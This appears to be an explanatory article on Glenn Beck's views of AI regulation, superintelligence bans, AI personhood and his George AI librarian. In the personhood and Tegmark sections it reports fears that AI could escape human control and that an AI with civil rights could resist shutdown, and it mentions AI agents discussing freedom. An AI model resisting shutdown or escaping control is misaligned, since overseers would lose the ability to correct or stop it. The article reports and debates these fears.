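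According to Roll Call, the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. But public ownership had some support on the right. President Trump said that month that he would discuss federal stakes with AI companies, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported that his administration already owned shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing firms. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed Sanders's bill but conceded that it appealed even to conservatives, Fortune (2026) reported. Altman then suggested that the leading companies each give 5 per cent of their shares to a public fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). Beck's objection to government partnerships applies to all these plans, including Trump's.

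### Making gods and merging with machines

Beck also thinks AI threatens the status of human beings. He believes that people have rights because God created them, so he finds it ominous that AI's builders might see themselves as creators. In Blaze Media's write-up of his conversation with Tegmark, Beck said that Altman believes he is creating God and that many people in Silicon Valley want to "meet God of their creation".

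Mind Matters' *High Tech Wizards Are Trying To Create a God in Their Own Image* (2024) also quoted Zuckerberg as saying that some in AI think they are "creating God", though he was describing other people, including some competitors. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has said that if people create thinking beings, the belief that humans "were made in the image of God" may "go out the window", according to National Catholic Reporter's *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI*. Hinton was predicting trouble for religion and did not say he wanted to build a god. For Altman, the write-up relies on his 2017 essay "The Merge", which imagines humans joining with machines to keep up with superhuman AI and designing "our own descendants". Beck's audience may well find this transhumanist ambition blasphemous, but it isn't a claim that AI is God.

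Beck has also asked of someone with a Neuralink implant, "Are you now AI, or are you a person?" The computer scientist David Gelernter once told him that machines that strengthen the body can improve human life, while machines that change how people think may destroy what makes them human. A paralysed patient who uses one of today's implants is as much a person as somebody with a pacemaker, but Gelernter's distinction will be harder to apply if an implant ever starts supplying its user's thoughts.

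Beck combined his two main arguments in his conversation with Stuckey. He said Altman wants to create a god because he thinks "he can control it", but that nobody ever will: "Everything we would do is a baby gate." A tyrant can use AI only while it obeys, so Beck must be describing two periods, the present, when people control AI, and a later one when nobody controls superintelligence. When Stuckey asked how to prevent this, Beck passed on a prediction from an unnamed senior contact in technology. Governments would forbid superintelligence as it approached, and if developers refused to stop, countries such as Russia and China might begin "offing people". No one can check this forecast, and it leaves Beck hoping that the same governments he expects to abuse AI will stop superintelligence.

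### The Prohibition on Artificial Personhood

In December 2025 Beck proposed a constitutional amendment to deny AI personhood, a legal status that would let an AI system hold rights or sue and be sued in its own name. He predicted that AI companies, and the AIs themselves, would soon campaign for AI civil rights. "If it has civil rights, no one can shut it down," he said, according to Blaze Media. He thought an AI with civil rights could also vote.

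The first of four clauses in the "Prohibition on Artificial Personhood" says that no AI could be a person under the Constitution or any federal or state law, "regardless of its capabilities or autonomy". This is already roughly the law. Federal appeals courts have ruled that an AI cannot be the inventor on a patent or the author of a copyrighted work. The clause would mainly stop later courts and legislatures from granting AI personhood, even if an AI turned out to be conscious.

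Clause 2 would deny AI civil rights, constitutional protections, standing to sue or be sued, and the privileges of "human-created legal persons such as corporations". It would leave corporations' own rights unchanged. Move to Amend (2025), a campaign against corporate power, wants a rival amendment that would limit constitutional rights to natural persons, excluding companies as well. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American law could allow an AI to control a limited liability company with no human members. It is unclear whether Beck's wording would prevent an AI from making decisions for a company that holds legal rights in this way.

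Denying AI "constitutional protections," as Beck's text does, could also restrict people's speech. Minnesota legislators proposed a state amendment in March 2026 to deny AI free-speech rights, and critics replied that it might also restrict people who use AI to write (Bomboy, 2026, *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has objected on similar grounds to a state amendment that singles out AI. Under Beck's text, a hostile government might argue that it could censor a chatbot because the chatbot has no rights. The chatbot's owner and readers would still have their own rights, but they might have to go to court to prove it.

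Clause 3 would give Congress and the states "concurrent power" to enforce the amendment, a phrase also used in the Eighteenth Amendment, which prohibited alcohol. Clause 4 protects the use of AI in "commerce, science, education, defense, or other lawful purposes", as long as nobody gives it rights. A company could therefore still build a superintelligence, an employer could replace its whole workforce and a government could watch its citizens, all without treating a machine as a person. The amendment would do nothing about serfdom, manipulation or surveillance, and it could prevent a loss of control only if a court order were what kept people from shutting down an AI.

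Beck's fear that machines will vote also treats personhood as all or nothing. A corporation is a legal person that can own property and sue, but it cannot vote, and a court can dissolve it. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should regulate*, the law professor Sital Kalantry called corporations the "emblematic case" of an entity with certain rights of people. Legislators could give AI only some of those powers. Beck might reply that courts have greatly expanded corporate rights since the nineteenth century, and that only an amendment could prevent the same expansion for AI. The companies' motives are less clear than he suggests. They could not freely sell or delete an AI that had civil rights, although they might welcome a narrower status that let them blame it for accidents.

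State legislators have worried about that last possibility. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) describes a bill that would stop people and businesses from escaping responsibility by blaming an AI. Beck's amendment has no such rule. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws against AI personhood. Tammy Nichols, an Idaho legislator, defended her state's law in terms close to Beck's, saying "we don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences" (quoted in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*). A Missouri bill would go further by declaring every AI non-sentient and barring AI systems from being anyone's spouse (Missouri House of Representatives, *HB 1769*). Beck's version is more sensible in one respect, since it doesn't require legislators to vote on whether a machine can feel.

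Arguments for giving AI some legal status rarely involve voting. In 2017 the European Parliament asked officials to consider making advanced robots "electronic persons", so that the robots could be held responsible for damage they caused. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, have argued that giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts could make people safer, because an AI with something to lose would have a reason to cooperate with humans. Their argument challenges Beck's view that rights would make AI more dangerous. But it depends on AIs having lasting goals that property would help them achieve, which is far from certain, and a powerful AI might use its property to gain more control.

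If an AI can suffer, its owners may also have a moral duty to give it some protection, even when that is inconvenient for them. Beck's best answer came in the February broadcast, when he discussed Moltbook, a site where AI agents wrote to one another about freedom and privacy. He said they had learned to talk this way from human writing, including that of civil rights movements, and warned, "Don't mistake output for agency." That is a good reason to distrust an AI that asks for rights. But Beck also said that a real awakening would show in what an AI did, especially if it had to give something up to act, and his amendment would deny rights even to an AI that passed this test.

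### George, the AI librarian

In January 2026, Beck launched his own AI, a "librarian" called George, as part of The Torch, a subscription service based on his collection of historical documents. Deseret News reported that George would answer only from George Washington's words, the writings of other founders, the books they would have read and the sermons they would have heard. Beck wanted Americans to learn about the founders from their own words instead of modern interpretations.

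Beck had some reason to distrust the large companies' chatbots. On one broadcast of The Glenn Beck Program, a guest said Meta's AI had invented a criminal record for him over the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and that he had not been in Washington at the time. Beck said George would avoid such errors because it ran on an isolated server where "every document is memorized verbatim". Gizmodo's *Glenn Beck Is Giving American History the Grokipedia Treatment* quotes him calling the result "verified, factual, memorized, first source truth".

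A closed library leaves less room for error, and readers can check an answer if it comes with a document. But a chatbot can still hallucinate, or invent false statements, because it has to choose passages and reword them. In 2024, Stanford researchers tested legal research tools that drew on databases of real cases and found that the tools gave false or misleading answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of questions.

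Critics were more concerned about what Beck had put in the library. He included thousands of sermons because, he said, "almost everything in the Declaration and Bill of Rights came from the pulpits". The New Republic called this an ideological reading of history built into a supposedly neutral source. In the preview, George appeared as a muscular Washington in a black T-shirt and said that America's biggest problem was moral, and that the country needed discipline, faith and character. The historian John Garrison Marks complained that nobody knew what material had gone into George, and that Beck had designed it to give the answers he wanted. The answer had some basis in Washington's own writing on religion and morality, but Washington left no opinion on the America of 2025, and Beck had asked George to "dumb it down" and use today's language, which took it further from the documents. Beck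 answered his critics on air that December, in The Glenn Beck Program's *What Glenn's Haters Got Wrong About 'George AI'* (2025).

Two years before George's launch, Beck had told listeners to fear the people who code the machine. By that reasoning, George gives them cause to be wary of Beck too. In the February broadcast, he described an experiment with "Glenn AI", a system that draws on everything he has said over the past 30 years. He and the system separately wrote monologues about AI agents. He said both were "100% my words" and wondered why the AI's version was so different from the real Glenn Beck.

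## His signature on the 2025 superintelligence statement and the American right

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its Statement on Superintelligence, and Beck was among the first people to sign. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is now dated March 2026, but an FLI newsletter confirms the October date.

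The statement names no country, regulator or penalty, and does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree or the public consents. Signing it did not commit Beck to anything. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and said it simply demanded adequate safety measures. That demand is much milder than the word "prohibition" suggests, which helps explain how people with very different views of government could all sign.

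Signatories of the 2025 superintelligence statement included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; Prince Harry; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Signatories from the right included Beck, the podcast host Steve Bannon, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. A newsletter reported almost 65,000 signatures, and a later list from the Future of Life Institute showed 134,015.

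### The poll released with it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a poll at the same time, for which the firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October. According to FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever do so. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* split that figure into 30 per cent who said never and 34 per cent who would accept it once it was confirmed to be safe. In the same poll, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible.

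Tegmark told Beck that less than 5 per cent of Americans wanted a race to superintelligence, and the press release said that 95 per cent did not. Both claims exaggerate the opposition. The pollster's full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), put 16 per cent of adults in a group that would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or faster. Another 16 per cent were somewhere in between.

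The wording may also have affected the answers. Before answering, respondents read that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take "months or even weeks", which is close to Beck's account of an overnight jump. The description was not one-sided, since they also read that superhuman AI might bring enormous benefits. The poll is good evidence that Americans were wary, but weaker evidence that they wanted any particular law, because respondents could support several policies at once and some backed policies that are hard to combine. Among people who used AI daily, for example, 39 per cent supported unrestricted development, but even more supported regulation.

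### The interview with Max Tegmark

Beck interviewed Tegmark on the day the statement came out. In the transcript, Glenn Beck's *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, he tells listeners that it was "just released a couple of hours ago". Tegmark did most of the arguing, and Blaze Media (2025) sorted his answers into four proposals:

1. Stop believing that superintelligence is inevitable.
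2. Recognise that neither the United States nor China could control it.
3. Make AI companies meet safety standards, as drug companies must.
4. Speak up, because most people share the worry.

Beck mainly asked questions and endorsed the petition. He said that losing control of technology would be "the end of humanity" and that technology would become "a master and not a tool". He also said that people had nothing to fear from AI if they remained its master. His last appeal went further than the statement. He warned that people would become slaves to "general intelligence or super intelligence" and then said, "It has to stop." Under the statement, companies could still build AGI as long as they stopped short of superintelligence.

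Tegmark's examples supported his argument, but some of the details were wrong. He said the world had rejected human cloning even though it would be profitable. Beck recalled that a scientist in China had done it anyway, and Tegmark replied that the Chinese government had jailed him. That scientist, He Jiankui, had edited the genes of embryos and hadn't cloned anyone, but the case does show China punishing a researcher who crossed an ethical line. Tegmark also said, according to the transcript, that a drug had left more than 100,000 American babies without arms or legs. The drug, thalidomide, harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide and very few in the United States, because an official at the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve it, which supports his argument for safety standards better than his own version did.

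### Whether he had changed his mind about regulation

Beck rejected regulation in both 2013 and 2023, but the prohibition he endorsed in 2025 would also require government enforcement. Officials would have to define superintelligence, inspect the data centres where companies might be building it, and punish violators.

Beck may be consistent in opposing an agency to manage the AI industry while wanting a law against superintelligence, just as someone can want fewer rules for medical research and a ban on human cloning. An agency that licenses AI companies year after year may grow close to them, and Beck fears that kind of partnership most. A flat ban on one product gives officials and companies less to bargain over.

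The statement's two conditions weaken this defence. If the ban ends when superintelligence is safe, somebody has to test systems and judge the evidence, which is most of what a regulator does. Beck had also argued in 2013 that nothing could stop the trend. He asked Tegmark several times how anyone could stop it, and said "Right" when Tegmark defended drug regulation. But he never explained why his earlier view had been wrong.

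Beck hinted at his thinking on 12 February 2026, in a broadcast transcribed as StationLM's *MAGA Goes Off on Pam Bondi's Hearing. Glenn Has Some Thoughts* (2026). He had asked George, his AI librarian, how the founders would treat an invention that might put half of Americans out of work. George's version of Washington wanted laws ready before the machine arrived. Its Franklin wanted to put the invention to work but "never let heat go ungoverned". Beck sided with Franklin because he too was betting on human ingenuity, though he said people had to be very careful. He thought Trump was closer to Hamilton, who would build the machine before a rival could. Beck admitted he had no idea whether Franklin would really have said this, so the exchange mainly shows Beck's own views. A ban on a machine that doesn't exist yet is much closer to Washington's answer, which Beck didn't choose.

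Three weeks later his name appeared on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which proposes extensive regulation. A ban on superintelligence is only one of its 33 principles. It also calls for independent reviewers who could forbid some highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them, safety tests for chatbots before release, labels on AI-generated content, and criminal penalties for some executives. Like Beck's proposed amendment, it rejects AI personhood, but it would also bar companies from escaping responsibility by blaming an AI.

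FLI brought the drafters together, according to *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*, an NBC News report. The drafters included the Congress of Christian Leaders, a teachers' union and the Progressive Democrats of America. One organisation attached a note saying that some of the liability rules needed more work. Beck attached no note, though few people who endorse 33 principles care equally about all of them.

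Together, the two signatures are a reversal for Beck, and the distinction between banning a product and managing an industry cannot explain the second signature. But he remained uncomfortable with government in general, as his attack on Sanders's ownership plan that June showed.

A proposed law soon showed how awkward this combination could be. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?*, published on Beck's own website, Chapados (2026) wrote that the bill might please critics of AI but could turn out to be "a classic case of bloated leftism". The bill's definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which makes it wider than the statement's. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, said that Sanders's legislation would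 also create a cabinet-level agency. Any version of the ban Beck endorsed would require some definition of superintelligence and some agency responsible for the ban.

### China and a race that nobody wins

The usual objection to an American ban is that China would carry on. Beck raised it himself, telling Tegmark, "China is rushing towards it. We're rushing towards it."

Tegmark answered that there are two races. In the first, countries compete for economic, military and technological dominance by building tools they can control. In the second, they compete to be the first to build a superintelligence that nobody can control. He called the second a "suicide race" because the winner would lose power along with everyone else. He compared the situation to the Cold War, in which the United States and the Soviet Union competed for decades without attacking each other with nuclear weapons. They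 didn't need to trust each other, because each side knew that an attack would be suicidal and that the other side knew it too. Beck seemed persuaded. He called the Chinese leaders "control freaks" and agreed that they would not want a machine running their country.

If Tegmark is right that nobody could control superintelligence, building it before China would not be a victory. But both governments would have to believe him. Nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, but experts disagree about whether people could control a superintelligence, and a government that thinks it can will want to build one first. The race to build better AI tools is also hard to separate from the race to superintelligence, because the same chips and research advance both. A country could enter the second race while thinking it was still in the first. Beck did not press Tegmark on either point, or ask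 how each country would check that the other had stopped.

By the following summer, Beck had put the rivalry with China first. On 4 August 2026, he responded to Altman's remark that humanity was now "in the singularity" by returning to his black hole comparison and saying, "You cannot reverse the engines." According to Blaze Media, his first priority was to "make sure that China doesn't control" the outcome, because AI would otherwise be "a surveillance tool for China". His second was for towns to "negotiate like hell" over data centres.

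Neither step would stop anyone from building superintelligence, and a town that sells its land for a good price helps a company build more computers. The China advice is compatible with the proposed ban, since America could compete over surveillance and weapons while both countries refused to build superintelligence. Tegmark's first race is that kind of competition. But if both countries can still refuse, the point of no return has not passed. Beck has used the black hole image so loosely over the years that the broadcast is poor evidence that he has given up on a ban. It does suggest that the ban has little effect on his practical advice.

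### Beck, Bannon and Republicans in office

Reuters named Bannon and Beck at the top of its story, *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*. Dastin wrote that the support of figures such as Bannon reflected "potentially growing AI unease among the populist right". Neither man had replied to his request for comment.

Bannon and Beck had different reasons for concern. Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, has often talked about jobs. In 2025 he warned that AI would destroy entry-level office jobs for people in their twenties, and he campaigned against a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. He had for years wanted the government to restrain technology companies, so a ban was easier for him to accept than for Beck. Beck also worries about jobs, but his deepest objections are religious. Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck spots a chilling pattern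 in AI* (October 2026) reported that he had compared AI to the Tower of Babel and to the Watchers, the angels in the Book of Enoch who teach humans forbidden skills. He asked whether AI was giving people knowledge they had not earned. Both men are hostile to transhumanism. Joe Allen, the former technology editor of Bannon's *War Room* podcast, also supported the March declaration and placed himself among its "quasi-Luddites".

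CBS News described the inclusion of Bannon and Beck as the organisers' attempt to appeal to Trump's movement while his staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from FLI, reported evidence of strong concern among the religious right and pointed to Moore, who was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. FLI recruited several well-known conservatives to sign, so they are not a representative sample of the right.

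No Republican then serving in Congress appears among the supporters FLI advertised. Its newsletter mentions seven former members of Congress "from both sides of the aisle". CBS found serving legislators on the list, but they were British and European. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures, so some Republican official may well have signed, but FLI would have had strong reason to publicise a sitting senator. Andy Biggs had put Beck's Grok 4 warning into a House hearing record three months earlier, but that did not amount to supporting a ban.

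### His audience and Republican voters

Beck's signature shows what he was willing to defend to his audience. He knows his listeners well and presumably thought he wouldn't lose many of them, but that doesn't mean they agreed with him. People listen to a talk show for many reasons, and FLI's count doesn't show how many people signed because Beck asked them to. Even a large response would reveal little about the listeners who heard him and didn't sign.

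National polls in 2025, which covered Republicans in general rather than Beck's listeners in particular, found little difference between the parties in how worried people were about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey that June, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, a Cobb County Courier article by political scientists who ran a national poll that April, described support in both parties for regulation. In the Bryson Gillette poll, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among both Republicans and Democrats, but the small group content to let companies build superhuman AI under current conditions leaned Republican.

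The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue". But it found that the parties differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. This difference could matter for the statement, whose first condition relies on scientists to say when the ban should end. Republicans have generally trusted scientists less in recent years, so some who want superintelligence stopped may not believe scientists who say development can safely resume.

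In 2026 an Annenberg poll found that majorities across party lines thought the government had not done enough to regulate AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. The declaration's own March poll of 1,004 likely voters found 69 per cent in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until it was proven safe. But in June the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) offered 1,007 likely voters more choices, and they preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. Many people who support a temporary ban may therefore be asking for safety rules, as Russell was.

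### Conservatives who disagreed

The argument on the right became much louder after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His post drew more than 150 million views within days. The conservative site Townhall reported the warning without scorn (Charles, 2026, *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030*), but others suspected a publicity campaign.

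Trump was the most important of the doubters. On 14 September he wrote, "The claim that 'AI is going to take over the World' is a Hoax," and called himself the nation's "Hoax Buster", according to Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (Moran, 2026), published by the conservative site PJ Media, reported that he also called for light regulation. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. But later that month he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Even his softer position was far from the statement Beck had signed.

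The day after Trump's posts, Will Cain's show on Fox asked whether Americans were living through "the biggest psy-op of the past decade" (FOX News Radio's *Trump Says the Fear Over AI Is a Hoax. Is He Right?*, 2026). The Daily Wire had already called Coxon's resignation "an op", arguing that Anthropic wanted to frighten the government into writing rules that would cripple its competitors. It noted that Coxon had worked there for only about five months and that groups funded by an Anthropic investor had promoted his post within minutes, and complained that nobody had explained how AI would kill everyone. But the column also said that letting AI companies "do whatever they want" was unwise, and asked for some controls. It cited a count of 22 governors and members of Congress who had answered Coxon with calls for regulation, including three Republicans: Ted Cruz, Anna Paulina Luna and Nathaniel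 Moran.

Two weeks later, *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026) pointed to reports that a public relations firm had been involved, although Coxon had denied having outside help. In November, Beck's own site published *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), which accused Anthropic of spreading fear to rig the industry's rules in its favour.

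A public relations firm can promote a true warning as easily as a false one, so these discoveries matter more for judging Coxon's candour than for judging the danger. The accusation about rigged rules deserves more attention, because large companies can often afford compliance costs that would ruin a small rival. That accusation is stronger against licensing than against a ban on superintelligence. A ban would stop Anthropic too, although it would also keep today's leaders ahead. Wilcox and Beck both distrust powerful AI companies, but Beck concludes that the companies are building something nobody can control, while Wilcox suspects that they profit from having people believe this.

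Sean Hannity, a bigger conservative host than Beck, gave airtime to the people most worried about AI. On 16 September, two days after Trump's posts, he interviewed Nate Soares about whether AI could escape human control (The Sean Hannity Show's *The AI Point of No Return*, 2026). Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which under its old name had supplied many of the ideas in Beck's *Cowards*. Three days later, The Sean Hannity Show's *Best of Hannity* (2026) featured Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who warned about self-improving AI and the concentration of power, which are roughly Beck's two arguments. The programme billed the conversation as a debate, so it doesn't show that Hannity agreed, but his listeners heard the case at length from someone who works on it full-time.
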